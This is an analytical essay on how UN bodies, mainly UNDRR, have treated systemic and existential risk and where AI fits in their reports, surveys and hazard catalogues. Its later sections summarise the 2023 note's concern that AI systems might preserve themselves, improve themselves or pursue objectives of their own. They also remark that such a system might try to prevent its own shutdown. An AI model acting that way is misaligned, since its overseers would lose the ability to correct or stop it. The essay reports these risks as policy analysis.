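# Systemic risk at the United Nations and its application to advanced AI

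## The 2019 Global Assessment Report and its idea of systemic risk

Systemic risk is danger that builds up inside a connected system, such as a banking network or the world grain trade, and may go unnoticed until a change in the system releases it. Economists use the term mainly for financial crises. Since 2019, United Nations bodies have applied it to global danger in general, and in recent years to artificial intelligence (AI). The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), which helps governments prevent disasters and limit the losses when they happen, gave an early and detailed account of the idea.

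UNDRR's mandate is to support the Sendai Framework, a voluntary agreement that UN member states adopted in 2015 and that runs until 2030. The previous framework dealt mostly with natural hazards such as earthquakes and floods. The Sendai Framework adds man-made, technological and biological hazards, and AI would count as technological if the agreement covers it at all. Governments report against seven targets, including lower mortality and wider early warning. *From Risk to Resilience*, an article from the UN's department for economic and social affairs, reports that the global disaster mortality rate has nearly halved, but that fewer than half of the least developed countries have an early warning system that covers several hazards.

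People who work on disasters split risk into three parts. The hazard is whatever may cause harm, exposure is who and what stands in its way, and vulnerability is how easily they come to harm. Two tsunamis described in UNDRR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2019) show how much exposure and vulnerability matter. The largest known tsunami struck Lituya Bay in Alaska in 1958 and did relatively little damage, because there was little there to destroy. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 was a far smaller wave, but it reached unprepared coastal populations in nearly a dozen countries and killed more than 230,000 people. A government can therefore reduce risk without predicting or controlling the hazard, by keeping houses off the shore or teaching people where to run. Longtermist forecasting, which grows out of the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority,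 instead starts with a specific event, such as human extinction caused by AI before 2100, and estimates its probability.

### What UNDRR means by systemic risk

The Global Assessment Report is UNDRR's flagship publication, and the 2019 edition was the fifth. Earlier editions gave figures for each country, such as its average annual loss. UNDRR dropped these figures in 2019 because, it argued, such calculations stop working once the list of hazards includes epidemics, industrial accidents and crop blights. For example, the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2015 killed more than 11,000 people and cost Guinea an estimated 9.4 per cent of its GDP, but a model that measures exposure by counting buildings would have captured almost none of this harm.

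Chapter 2 proposes an alternative to traditional risk analysis, which UNDRR compares to looking at the Himalayas from above the clouds, where the peaks look separate because the range connecting them is hidden. UNDRR defines its terms in a box and says that the field has no commonly accepted vocabulary. It defines systemic risk as risk embedded in a system that nobody regards as a risk, so that nobody generally tracks or manages it. Systems analysis shows, however, that it has a "latent or cumulative risk potential" to harm the performance of the whole system when some of the system's characteristics change. The chapter's example is the housing bubble before 2008, which was invisible until it burst.

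The definition does not quite fit the way UNDRR uses the term. Later in the same chapter, UNDRR calls climate change a systemic risk and says it has perhaps the most developed system of global governance of any risk. Climate change is clearly tracked, which does not match the definition. The term seems to cover both risk that is hidden and risk that spreads. The difference matters in practice because governments need to look harder to find hidden risks, but they can limit a spreading risk by loosening connections or adding buffers, even when everyone already knows about the danger.

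UNDRR then distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. A car is complicated: it has thousands of parts, but an engineer can understand the whole by studying each part and how they fit together. A traffic jam is complex because it arises from the way drivers react to one another, so inspecting individual cars would not reveal it. UNDRR argues that most risk-management tools treat the world as complicated rather than complex, and that their designers often leave out complexity on purpose to keep the calculations manageable. This simplification may do little harm when an insurer prices earthquake cover, but it fails when interactions cause most of the damage.

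A second distinction separates risk from uncertainty. Risk, in the chapter's usage, is the part of the unexpected to which analysts can attach probabilities. Uncertainty is the rest, where the information is missing, or nobody sees that it matters, or nobody could ever have it. UNDRR holds that some of the uncertainty in any complex system will always resist measurement. (On that usage a good deal of "systemic risk" is really systemic uncertainty, but the name has stuck.)

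Three mechanisms explain how a small disturbance becomes a large one.

- In a **cascade**, harm passes from one system to the next. Hurricane Maria stopped production at a major medical supplier in Puerto Rico in 2017, and hospitals around the world ran short of intravenous bags, whose cost rose by 600 per cent. Decades of underinvestment in the island's power grid had made the stoppage long.
- In a **feedback loop**, the effects of a disturbance come back and strengthen it. If satellite navigation failed, deliveries would run late, the delays would jam later orders, and services that planners assume to be independent could fail together.
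- **Simultaneous shocks** overwhelm buffers that would have coped with any one of them.

UNDRR says that systemic risks may be easy to reduce at an early stage if someone notices them and has the authority to act. It hopes to spot them through what it calls precursor signals, which are early anomalies in how a system behaves.

### From a failed harvest to food prices

The most developed example in the chapter is multiple breadbasket failure, the loss of crops in several of the world's main grain regions at once. When drought or heat ruins the harvest in one region, importers normally buy from another, and this trade limits the rise in prices. But if a second and a third region fail in the same season, importers have nowhere else to buy. Past some threshold, each further failure does more damage than the one before.

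Markets outside farming then add to the shock. According to UNDRR, severe drought and heat had reduced production in the food price crisis of 2007–2008, and energy prices, exchange rates and loose fiscal and monetary policy amplified the effect. American ethanol policy tied crop prices to oil prices. In a slower loop, changes in financial markets can prompt farmers to clear more land or farm it more intensively, and the environmental damage eventually makes the climate, and so the harvests, more erratic. The people who might interrupt this loop plan over different periods. Climate modellers typically look as far as 2100, while investors judge results over one or a few years.

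The passage gives no probability for such a failure and no estimate of how far prices would rise, but it helps explain why a simple estimate of the probability would be too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two regions loses its harvest one year in twenty. If the losses are independent, both harvests fail together once in 400 years (1/20 × 1/20). But if the same weather pattern affects both regions, so that a failure in one raises the chance of failure in the other to one in four, both fail together once in 80 years (1/20 × 1/4). An analyst who knew each region's risk exactly but ignored the link would underestimate the probability of a double failure by a factor of five.

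Real dependence can be harder to spot than this because it may be strongest at the extremes. River basins in Central and Eastern Europe tend to peak together because they share patterns of atmospheric circulation, and UNDRR says flood models do not yet account for this enough. It recommends copulas, statistical functions that join the separate probability distributions of several variables into one joint distribution and let the modeller choose how closely the extremes move together. This is good advice. It also recommends a tool for estimating probabilities accurately, although the chapter later criticises prediction.

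### The case against prediction

UNDRR reads the Sendai Framework as requiring a move away from "an obsession with prediction and control" and towards an ability to live with ambiguity and uncertainty. UNDRR gives several reasons for this. Most risk models draw on historical data and assume that the future will resemble the past, but a changing climate and a more connected economy weaken that assumption every year. Recent extreme events have not followed the patterns people expected from the records. Small changes can grow into large and irreversible ones, so a slight error about the starting point can ruin a forecast. Statistical associations that held for decades may also break down under new conditions.

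These are reasonable points about forecasts based on past frequencies. The best support for them may be the discussion of industrial accidents in Chapter 3, which covers particular hazards. Accident statistics count only the failures that became accidents, and the danger in a chemical plant can change quickly when someone alters a process, so a record without accidents may be very weak evidence that a plant is safe. The remedy UNDRR describes there is to collect other evidence, such as near misses and indicators of how well a plant manages safety.

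But the same chapter also describes predictions that work. Seismologists can now project earthquake probabilities for some areas over thirty years, and Turkey used a model of expected losses to set up an earthquake insurance pool. The recommendations in chapter 2 still rely on prediction, since they include stochastic simulation, which means running a model many times with random inputs to see how often each outcome occurs. Searching for precursor signals is also a form of forecasting, because anyone who raises an alarm is predicting that trouble is now more likely than usual, and may be wrong. UNDRR has good grounds to reject confidence in a single number based on a calm past, but not to reject prediction as broadly as its slogan does.

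The report's main example is the financial crisis of 2008. UNDRR writes that early warning systems were in place before the crisis but missed what now look like clear signals. It reports that the calculated probability of a financial crisis in 2007 was between 0.6 and 1 per cent for the United States and between 0.6 and 3.4 per cent for the United Kingdom. UNDRR gives no source for these figures and does not describe the models behind them.

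An event with a probability of 1 per cent should happen about once in a hundred tries, so the crisis does not prove that the forecast was wrong. The crisis is still evidence, and if a rival model had put the chance at 10 per cent, it would favour the rival by ten to one. That is strong evidence, but it would not settle the matter for someone who had good reason to trust the first model. The same crisis hit both countries, so they do not count as two independent failures.

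What would settle it is a longer record. One common way to score forecasts, the Brier score, takes the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so that lower is better. Compare a forecaster who says 1 per cent every year for a century with one who says 10 per cent:

| Crises in 100 years | Total score for "1 per cent" | Total score for "10 per cent" |
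|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 9.81 | 9.00 |

One year's outcome is not enough to judge which of two forecasters gives better yearly odds of a crisis. The one who gave lower odds looks foolish in a year when a crisis happens, but is still the better forecaster if the century brings only that one crisis, while the other is better if it brings ten. UNDRR offers only a single year as evidence.

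The same passage contains a better argument, which is about institutions. On this account, each part of the financial system behaved rationally within its own mandate, and together they reinforced the boom. Hardly any organisation had the means to study the system as a whole, so nobody was responsible for the problem. This could be true whether the 1 per cent figure was well judged or far too low. If it was too low, a model that took proper account of the links between banks might have done better. The "clear signals" need more caution, because they are clear in hindsight. To know how useful they were, one would have to count how often similar signals appeared and no crisis followed.

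Where prediction is unreliable, UNDRR mainly advises governments to work in a loop: explore the system, develop scenarios, decide how much risk is tolerable, try a strategy, watch the results and adapt. This is sensible for many problems and requires less foresight. But UNDRR adds that trial and error is "not suggested for nodes with catastrophic potential", meaning the parts of a network whose failure would be a catastrophe. This exception matters a great deal, because trial and error only works if people survive the errors and learn from them. People may not survive the first failure of such a part, so planners have to judge beforehand which parts are that dangerous. That judgement is a prediction, whether or not it includes a number. Resilience and early signals are still useful in these cases, but they do not replace that prediction.

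### Where AI appears

Chapter 2 mostly describes AI as helpful. UNDRR wants a changing map of the world's risks and the links between them, and expects AI and human judgement together to find anomalies in it. In discussing "collective intelligence", which combines human minds, machine intelligence and processing power, it predicts that AI will help disaster agencies save lives and reduce damage, so long as someone evaluates the systems properly. It also raises concerns about fairness and "black box" decisions that were common at the time.

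In the chapter, UNDRR argues that this help has limits, because machine learning can process large amounts of data about complex systems but cannot solve coordination problems that depend on trust between people. It also says that machines need probabilities, whereas people within a network of trust can decide under radical uncertainty by attaching values to their choices. The claim about coordination is plausible, but the claim that machines need probabilities is doubtful as a general rule, since a programmer can easily write a decision procedure without them, such as one that picks the option with the least bad worst case. A better reason to leave such decisions to people is that they have to live with the outcome.

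The 2019 Global Assessment Report describes AI as a source of danger in two places. The first is a discussion of automated farming. Large farms increasingly rely on smart technology, such as robotic milking machines, and the networks that connect farms, transport and food processors give attackers new ways in. A cyberattack could spread through the food supply, and AI is one of several things that make the supply easier to attack. The second is a paragraph on cybersecurity, which calls AI "a double-edged sword" because it can help both to protect networks and to attack them. UNDRR adds that malicious interference with AI systems themselves will become a problem as those systems take control of physical equipment.

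None of these passages discusses an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it. The gap is easy to understand, because the chapter came out in May 2019, when large language models were still a research subject and the milking robot was a fair example of AI at work. But the cybersecurity paragraph refers readers to chapter 3 for the risks of technological innovation, and AI is not among the ten groups of hazards covered there, which range from earthquakes and tsunamis to nuclear accidents and environmental damage.

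The 2019 Global Assessment Report contains little on existential risk beyond a definition. The term usually refers to the risk of human extinction or unrecoverable collapse. UNDRR defines it as the risk of a fundamental, irreversible change in how all systems perform, seen from "a specific perspective", and gives as an example the threat climate breakdown poses to human survival. Taken literally, it would include irreversible changes for the better, and the perspective could be that of a species, a nation or a firm. The definition also provides no way to rank existential risks. UNDRR returned to the subject, and to AI, in separate studies from 2023.

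### The Global Risk Assessment Framework

Chapter 2 ends with UNDRR's plan for a Global Risk Assessment Framework (GRAF). In its 2019 progress report on the Sendai Framework, the United Nations warned that the world was creating disaster risk faster than it was reducing it, and that a poor understanding of systemic risk was hindering policy. UNDRR proposed GRAF as a remedy. It would give decision makers, from city councils to global bodies, shared data, models and working methods for seeing how their risks connect. UNDRR planned to design and build GRAF, then scale it up, with work running to 2030.

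The plan's technical core was sound and fairly conventional. Researchers would run several models of the same problem and compare them to show where they disagreed. They would give priority to data on vulnerability, which experts considered badly underdeveloped. The plan allowed for both probabilistic and non-probabilistic models, another sign that UNDRR never meant to abandon quantitative methods. Its diagram of GRAF for 2020 onwards lists hazards from earthquakes and drought to chemical and nuclear ones, but does not include AI.

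The plan also doesn't say how to judge whether GRAF is good at spotting danger. It lists other kinds of results, such as cheaper models, more users and "transformed behaviours". A service that promises to detect precursor signals should record the warnings it gave, what followed them, and which disasters came without a warning. Without that record, UNDRR's complaint about the bankers' early warning systems could also be made about GRAF, and there would be less evidence to settle it.

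UNDRR launched GRAF in Geneva in May 2019, at the conference for which it had prepared the Global Assessment Report. The GEM Foundation, which models earthquakes, welcomed GRAF as a new international framework in *Big boost to global risk management with the launch of UNDRR GRAF* (2019) and traced its design to a group of 32 experts. COVID-19, a very clear case of cascading risk, followed less than a year later. In *Shifting the paradigm*, Gordon and Williams (2020) again presented GRAF as the way to move from managing disasters to managing risks. The article was the last of eight that Marc Gordon of UNDRR co-wrote on the pandemic and systemic risk.

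The project's stated aims vary in ambition. UNDRR's *Global Risk Assessment Framework*, a short notice from 2019, describes the aim as identifying anomalies and precursor signals in time for decision makers to act. An undated UNDRR page describes it as helping partners understand the changing nature of risk, so that they can expand and speed up their work on resilience. The second aim is useful but much more modest than warning of another crisis like that of 2008.

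## UNDRR's later studies of existential risk and AI

In 2023 UNDRR published two studies that treat AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe, a subject the 2019 Global Assessment Report had barely discussed. Much of the thinking came from people who study human extinction rather than floods and earthquakes. Maxime Stauffer, the first author of both studies, headed the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss organisation that UNDRR describes as working to reduce global catastrophic risks by helping policymakers understand them. A year earlier, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had addressed disaster officials at a UN conference session on the wider scope of the Sendai Framework. In *Statement from Clarissa Rios Rojas on behalf of CSER*, Rios Rojas (2022) introduced existential risk and acknowledged that the global south had other problems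 to deal with at the time.

### The thematic study of 2023

UNDRR published the earlier study, *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), as part of its midterm review of the Sendai Framework. Its premise is that technology is making the worst case at a global scale more likely, and it concentrates on biotechnology and AI. UNDRR accepts that the risks of new technologies were often small compared with their benefits in the past, but says that this no longer holds because technology now changes faster than the institutions that manage its risks. Technologies usually have unintended effects, often cause accidents, and are sometimes misused.

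UNDRR also holds that existential risk falls within the Sendai Framework. This seems right, because the framework covers technological and biological hazards. These include engineered pandemics, and it would be odd to exclude them because their worst outcome is extreme. But including existential risk has few consequences. A country that halved the risk of an AI catastrophe would not improve the mortality figures it reports under the framework, because nobody has yet died in one.

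Stauffer set out the argument about AI at an online workshop in May 2023. According to IRDR's *New Technology vs Disaster Risk Reduction* (2023), a summary from the research programme that organised the event, Stauffer started from the premise that people need language to produce and exchange knowledge, and need knowledge to act together. AI may change how a society uses knowledge and how information spreads, and if governance fails, that change may escalate into an existential risk. This argument is about coordination and does not depend on an AI turning against its makers. Poor coordination alone would still leave a society far from extinction, so the argument depends on some further event, such as a pandemic or a nuclear crisis, which bad information could plausibly make harder to manage.

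Stauffer called reactive governance the core vulnerability. Regulation develops more slowly than the data about a risk, and much more slowly than the technology, so a government that waits for data will regulate late. Stauffer proposed three improvements to how governments carry out the Sendai Framework, with particular attention to technological hazards. The diagnosis is plausible, but acting on it would require governments to rely on prediction, which UNDRR had criticised in 2019. The study's claim that the worst case is "increasingly likely" is also about probability, though UNDRR gives no figure.

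### Which hazards could become global catastrophes?

The other study, a September 2023 briefing note titled *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, examines which hazards from an existing list could grow into a catastrophe. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) define their terms much more clearly than UNDRR had in 2019. A global catastrophic risk could kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or alter humanity's future course, but leaves recovery possible. Existential risk has its usual meaning of extinction or irreversible collapse. Stauffer and colleagues admit that the 10 per cent threshold is arbitrary and mention a rival proposal of 25 per cent, combined with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

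They compare the threshold with COVID-19, which killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, and say that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times larger. Ten per cent of the world's roughly eight billion people is 800 million, which is far more deaths than disaster agencies normally plan for and 40 to 130 times the toll of COVID-19, depending on the estimate.

The list came from the Hazard Information Profiles, a catalogue that UNDRR and the International Science Council, a body representing scientific organisations, completed in 2021. It had 302 entries in eight types, from hailstorms to financial shocks. Each profile gives a definition, a scientific description and examples of causes, impacts and ways to manage the risk. Their *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) gives the original rules for inclusion. A hazard had to be able to affect a community, have a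 measurable place and time, and be something people could prepare for or respond to. The compilers left out cascading hazards, underlying drivers such as climate change, and complex human activities that they could not reduce to a few distinct hazards. These rules make the catalogue usable but exclude much of what UNDRR means by systemic risk.

Stauffer and colleagues sent a survey to specialists in all eight types, whom they found through expert groups linked to UNDRR, and used 254 of the responses. For each hazard they calculated an agreement score, which is the share of those answering who thought that it could escalate. Twenty-six respondents said that international armed conflict could and none said that it could not, so it scored 100 per cent. For flash floods the split was 38 to 39, a score of 49 per cent. They dropped any hazard with fewer than five answers and kept the ten with the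 highest scores, in no particular order:

| Type | Hazards selected |
|---|---|
| Social | Armed conflict between states; damage to the environment from war |
| Technological | Nuclear weapons and the winter they could cause; radioactive substances; breakdown of infrastructure; failures of and attacks on the Internet of things (networked devices) |
| Biological | Harmful algal blooms; microbes that resist drugs; deadly pandemics |
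| Geological | Gases and aerosols from volcanoes |

Some of the ten clearly belong. The note cites an estimate that a nuclear winter could starve up to five billion people, and another that a very large volcanic eruption could deprive between 1 and 2.9 billion people of their food supply. Including harmful algal blooms is much harder to justify. The note says they kill fish, poison people who eat contaminated shellfish and damage fish farms, and it ends by warning of "a major environmental crisis", but nothing it describes would lead to 800 million deaths. Asteroid impact is missing from the ten, even though the note gives it as an example of an event that might directly cause extinction and the catalogue has entries for both meteorite impacts and near-Earth objects.

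The scoring may explain part of this. A score based on shares ignores how many people answered, so five votes to none counts for as much as 26 to none. Suppose that experts in general are evenly split on some hazard. Five of them chosen at random would all say yes one time in 32, and across a catalogue of 302 hazards a few such accidents would not be surprising. Twenty-six out of 26 would happen by luck about once in 67 million tries. Stauffer and colleagues give the counts only for armed conflict and flash floods, so a reader cannot tell whether algal blooms made the list on thirty answers or on five. (The note also calls the ten the "most reported" hazards, which is a different measure. By the number of people saying yes, flash floods would beat armed conflict by 38 to 26.)

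A more basic problem is that respondents probably took "escalate" to mean something weaker than killing a tenth of humanity, such as growing into a major regional disaster. About half of those who answered said that flash floods could escalate, yet it is very hard to imagine a flash flood that deadly. There is no reason to think that they read the word more strictly for algal blooms or radiation.

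The score also does not measure likelihood, and the note gives no probability of catastrophe for any of the ten hazards. Its one comparable figure is a one-in-six chance per century of a very large eruption, but the death toll from such an eruption would depend on food stocks, trade and how governments responded. The survey is reasonable evidence of what disaster specialists worry about, but it is weak as a ranking of threats to humanity. Governments with limited budgets would need some idea of probability to choose between the ten hazards.

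### AI as a "transformative process"

AI was not in the catalogue, so nobody could vote on it. Respondents pointed out that both AI and climate change were missing. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that this was because they bring many hazards together or are still emerging. They do not report how many people mentioned AI, so its inclusion in the note rests on less evidence than that of the ten hazards, whose scoring was itself weak. The other half of the project, a review of the literature on catastrophic risk, does support including AI, which is a standard topic in that literature.

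The note classes AI as a "transformative process" that can create or worsen other hazards in several ways. Governments and other groups may deploy autonomous weapons, AI propaganda and AI cyberattacks. Automated decisions could accidentally escalate a crisis between nuclear powers, or miss the start of a new pandemic. Researchers with bad intentions could use AI to design deadlier pathogens. The note describes the danger as greatest where advanced systems control large resources, critical infrastructure or military forces.

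But the note also calls AI an existential risk "in and of itself". It says that future systems that pursue goals might learn to improve themselves or try to preserve themselves, to pursue objectives that they had developed on their own and that people could not inspect. It describes misalignment as a failure of AI systems to follow goals that their creators conveyed imperfectly. It calls for work on specifying goals, making systems robust, and checking and interpreting what they do. In 2019 UNDRR's main concerns about AI had been biased decisions and hacked milking robots, so this was a large change in four years.

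The stronger claim, that AI is an existential risk in itself, has thin support, however. The note cites the thematic study for it, which has the same first author and came out a few months earlier. The survey did not test the claim, and the note does not estimate how likely such systems are or argue in any detail that they would defeat human control. The claim may well be true, but a sceptical official would have to check it against the technical literature on AI safety, some of which the note cites in passing.

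The two descriptions also lead to different policies. If AI mainly makes other hazards worse, health ministries, arms-control bodies and power companies can deal with much of the risk in their existing work. If AI is a danger in itself, someone has to oversee the AI systems and the firms that build them, and none of those bodies has that job.

The Simon Institute paid for the literature review and the survey, and two of its staff, Stauffer and Konrad Seifert, wrote the note with Jenty Kirsch-Wood of UNDRR, Anne-Sophie Stevance of the International Science Council, Lara Mani and Lalitha Sundaram of the Cambridge centre, and Sarah Dryhurst of University College London. An organisation devoted to catastrophic risk thus helped fund and write a UN publication urging governments to take such risk more seriously, which is a reason to look closely at the method, though the note states the funding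 openly. The survey's respondents came from UNDRR's own networks, which lessens this concern. Their naming AI is more informative than the same answer from existential-risk researchers, who would have given it almost automatically.

### Shared characteristics and circuit-breakers

Nobody can list every future hazard, so Stauffer and colleagues identify ten features that escalating hazards share, in the hope that institutions built around these features would also cope with unforeseen hazards. Four features concern the harm, which grows exponentially, reaches the whole world, cascades from one system to the next and changes societies irreversibly. Three concern institutions, since these hazards overwhelm emergency services, erode the trust that cooperation needs, and require governments to share responsibility. The last three are uncertainty, novelty (often as a by-product of development)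 and, for some of the hazards, technological origins.

The note uses AI as an example of only one characteristic, uncertainty, because systems become harder to predict as they become more autonomous. Technological origins and novelty clearly apply to AI too, as does shared responsibility, because people in one country use systems built by firms in another. Exponential growth applies to software that can copy itself, although a flaw in a widely used model would not need to spread, because every user would already have it. Whether an AI failure would cascade, overwhelm emergency services or do irreversible damage depends on what people have connected the system to. UNDRR's older term for this is exposure, which governments can reduce, for instance by keeping AI systems out of power grid controls.

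It is less clear that the ten features identify the right hazards. Showing this would require checking that hazards which stay local lack the features, and the note does not make that comparison. Its own examples suggest that some features would fail the test. The authors say that all their historical examples come from hazards with limited potential to escalate. One is Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,200 people in the United States in 2005 and which they use to show how a disaster can overwhelm emergency services. Katrina shares this feature with a nuclear winter, so the feature cannot do much to distinguish the two.

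A more useful idea is the circuit-breaker, an action that slows or stops a disaster while it is still growing. Acting early can make a large difference. If the harm doubled every week, for example, a response that came three weeks late would have to deal with eight times as much of it. The note gives no examples of circuit-breakers, but there are some candidates for AI. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders, which would obstruct the path from an AI-designed pathogen to a pandemic, whichever model had designed it. A rule that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons would obstruct another path to disaster.

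These measures suit cases where AI amplifies another hazard, because they act on that hazard. They are less reliable against the self-preserving systems that the note also describes, because such a system, unlike a virus under quarantine, might try to prevent its own shutdown. Someone must also decide beforehand what should trip the breaker. If the threshold is too low, officials will learn from false alarms to ignore the breaker, and if it is too high, the breaker will trip too late.

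The note advises governments to give most attention to the hazards with the greatest potential to escalate, whereas current risk assessments favour the likely and frequent ones. It adds, sensibly, that risks on this scale probably belong with the central parts of government and not with already burdened disaster agencies. It also says that planning for realistic worst cases increases resilience to all disasters, including the most likely ones. This is surely true of some preparations, such as emergency food stocks, but money spent preparing for a nuclear winter will not build the flood defences that a town needs if it floods every spring.

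### The background review and the 2025 catalogue

UNDRR's *Global Risk Dialogue* announced two follow-up meetings for 13 and 20 November, one on research and the other on governance. The literature review behind the 2023 note appeared much later. Sundaram and Mani (2025) explain in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* that UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned the review to inform the note, so it is not a second assessment of the note's findings.

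The review helps explain how the two communities came to work together. Sundaram and Mani follow an earlier history by Beard and Torres in dividing the study of existential risk into three waves. The first wave began with scientists worried about their own discoveries, above all the atomic bomb, who tended to trace a simple chain from a single hazard to disaster. In the second, philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk", defined it by what humanity stood to lose. Researchers in the third wave come from many disciplines and treat catastrophe as something that arises in connected systems, which is close to UNDRR's own view. The 2023 note shares the third wave's aims, but its method of picking hazards from a list is closer to the first. It begins with hazards because most of the literature on catastrophic risk does so.

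Sundaram and Mani also report that authors in the United States and Britain produced 64.8 per cent of the recent academic literature they found on these risks, while authors in Africa produced 1.1 per cent. Sundaram and Mani know of no institution in Africa or Asia that works explicitly on the subject. This is a practical weakness for a UN body, which has to persuade governments everywhere.

The catalogue was the obvious place to act on the note, since Stauffer and colleagues had offered their findings for its next revision and had identified AI as an omission. UNDRR and the International Science Council began that revision in 2023, led by Kirsch-Wood and Stevance, who had both co-written the note. It involved 330 authors and reviewers. UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) reports that the revised catalogue contains 281 hazards.

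AI still has no profile. The preliminary version's full list of 282 hazards adds entries for space debris, marine heatwaves and tunnel failure, but none for AI or for climate change as a whole. The compilers also reorganised the cyber hazards into profiles such as malware, denial of service and supply chain attack. In doing so, they broke up the entry for the Internet of things, one of the ten hazards that the survey had selected. Their report mentions machine learning as a reason to make the catalogue easier for software to read.

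There is a fair argument for leaving AI out of the catalogue, but only for harms that resemble a hazard already listed. The compilers merged several tsunami profiles into one because a tsunami affects people in the same way whether an earthquake or a volcano causes it. By that reasoning, the existing entry for blackouts already covers a blackout caused by an AI system. An AI system that pursued its own objectives against its operators would not resemble any listed hazard, although it would fit the UN's broad definition of a hazard, which covers any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause loss of life or serious disruption.

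The revised profiles also leave little room for AI as a cause. Each now has a diagram showing which hazards can trigger the profiled hazard and which hazards it can trigger. The diagrams identify hazards by their catalogue number, which AI does not have. They also leave out amplifying relationships, which are the kind that the 2023 note mostly ascribes to AI. Authors can mention these only in the text of a profile.

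The omission matters because governments use the catalogue. It supplies the standard names for UNDRR's databases of disaster losses, and the Maldives drew on it for its national strategy for 2024 to 2030. A government using the catalogue as a checklist would find hail, locusts and snakebite on it, but would have to add AI itself. UNDRR and the International Science Council recommend that future revisions look harder for emerging hazards, and the new numbering system lets them add entries without renumbering the rest.

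## From "Our Common Agenda" to the Declaration on Future Generations

UNDRR's studies came from one office and were not binding. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more ambitious proposal, asking governments to create new arrangements for global catastrophes and for people not yet born. He wrote that some global risks are existential, and that humanity gained the power to cause its own extinction at the start of the nuclear age. New technology, climate change and diseases that jump from animals to people now posed extreme risks on several connected fronts.

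Guterres wanted governments to define these risks better but not to wait for agreed definitions before acting, because preparing for a disaster costs far less than failing to. That comparison leaves out probability. Spending $1 billion a year to prevent a loss of $1 trillion pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of the loss by more than 0.1 percentage points. Many measures against pandemics would probably do so.

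The report discusses AI elsewhere, under a proposed agreement on digital technology called the Global Digital Compact. Guterres suggested that the agreement could promote regulation to keep AI "aligned with shared global values". The passage on extreme risks lists pandemics, wars, biological attacks, cyberattacks on infrastructure, nuclear events, environmental disasters and "technological or scientific developments gone awry". AI could fall under that last phrase, but Guterres did not name it there. Governments kept the two subjects separate over the next three years, negotiating AI as a digital issue and covering catastrophes and future generations in other texts.

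Guterres proposed a Futures Lab to gather data on long-term risks, a global risk report every five years, an Emergency Platform for responding to disasters, and a Declaration on Future Generations with a Special Envoy to promote it. Governments were to settle the main points at a Summit of the Future, which met in September 2024, a year later than he had suggested.

### The global risk report and its survey

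In the survey questionnaire, the United Nations (2024) promised to launch the risk report before the summit. The report did not come out until 3 July 2025, according to *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities*, a statement from The Independent Panel, which works on pandemic preparedness.

For the *Global Risk Report* (United Nations, 2024), researchers collected more than 100 risks from over 40 existing reports and cut them to 28. To help with the cut, a forecasting centre at the University of Denver estimated how likely each risk was to occur by 2050, but the published rankings are based on survey respondents' opinions. The survey drew 1,786 responses between February and May 2024. The researchers kept 1,111 and discarded the rest, mostly because they were incomplete. Of those kept, 83 came from official government representatives, and 46 per cent came from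 Europe and Northern America.

Respondents rated each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined the two ratings into an importance score. "AI and frontier technologies" ranked 17th of 28 with a score of 31.0, while inaction on climate change ranked first with 37.2. The scores appear to be products of the two ratings, which would make the maximum 49. If so, AI would have ranked 11th with ratings just over 0.1 points higher on each scale, so its exact rank means little.

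The severity scale is a bigger problem because it stops at "extremely severe impact", so a respondent who feared mass unemployment and one who feared human extinction could both have chosen 7. The UN's definition of the AI risk mentions inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation, but not the loss of human control. Misinformation, cybersecurity breakdown and the concentration of power in technology firms were also separate entries, so respondents probably recorded some of their worry about AI there instead.

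AI did rank first among the risks that respondents expected to seriously harm a large part of humanity in the next one to seven years. Forty-two per cent chose that period for AI, one point more than for a new pandemic. The question was only about timing, although SDG Knowledge Hub's headline, *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, makes the result sound like a ranking of danger. Misinformation could not have ranked first for that period, because 84 per cent of respondents thought it was already doing serious harm.

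Respondents also rated international institutions' preparedness for AI at 4.1 out of 7, slightly below the average of 4.3. The UN therefore counts AI among eleven "Global Vulnerabilities", risks that respondents considered both important and poorly covered. It has promised a second report by December 2026.

### The Emergency Platform

Guterres set out his plan for responding to disasters, the Emergency Platform, in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), a policy brief for the summit. The platform would be a set of protocols that the Secretary-General could activate in a complex global shock, rather than a standing body. A complex global shock is an event that severely disrupts life for a large share of the world's population and has further effects in several sectors. Guterres counted at least two so far this century, COVID-19 and the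 cost-of-living crisis of 2022.

The Secretary-General would decide when to activate the platform, but would first consult the governments or regional bodies concerned, the agencies that already handle that type of crisis, the General Assembly's president and, where appropriate, the Security Council's. The decision would depend on how severe the shock was, how far it reached, how many sectors it involved and whether an existing mechanism could cope. The brief sets no numerical thresholds. In 2021 Guterres said a large enough crisis would trigger the platform automatically, but by 2023 "automatically" seems to have meant only that the Secretary-General would not need a new vote from governments.

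Once active, the platform would bring together willing governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies, civil society groups and outside experts. Participants would have to make a specific commitment, such as money, technical help or a policy change, and be accountable for delivering it. Agencies would lend staff from a roster they had drawn up beforehand. The platform would run for a fixed period, which the Secretary-General could extend, and the General Assembly would receive regular reports.

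The brief lists seven kinds of shock: climatic or environmental events, pandemics, biological incidents, breaks in the global flow of goods, people or money, disruption in cyberspace or of digital connections, a major event in outer space, and unforeseen "black swan" events. AI is not on the list, though an AI disaster would not be ruled out, since the last item covers anything. The omission matters more for preparation. Investigating a misbehaving AI system and restarting a power grid mostly require different experts, and a roster will include the right ones only if somebody has thought beforehand about what they would face.

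### An AI-enabled attack on infrastructure

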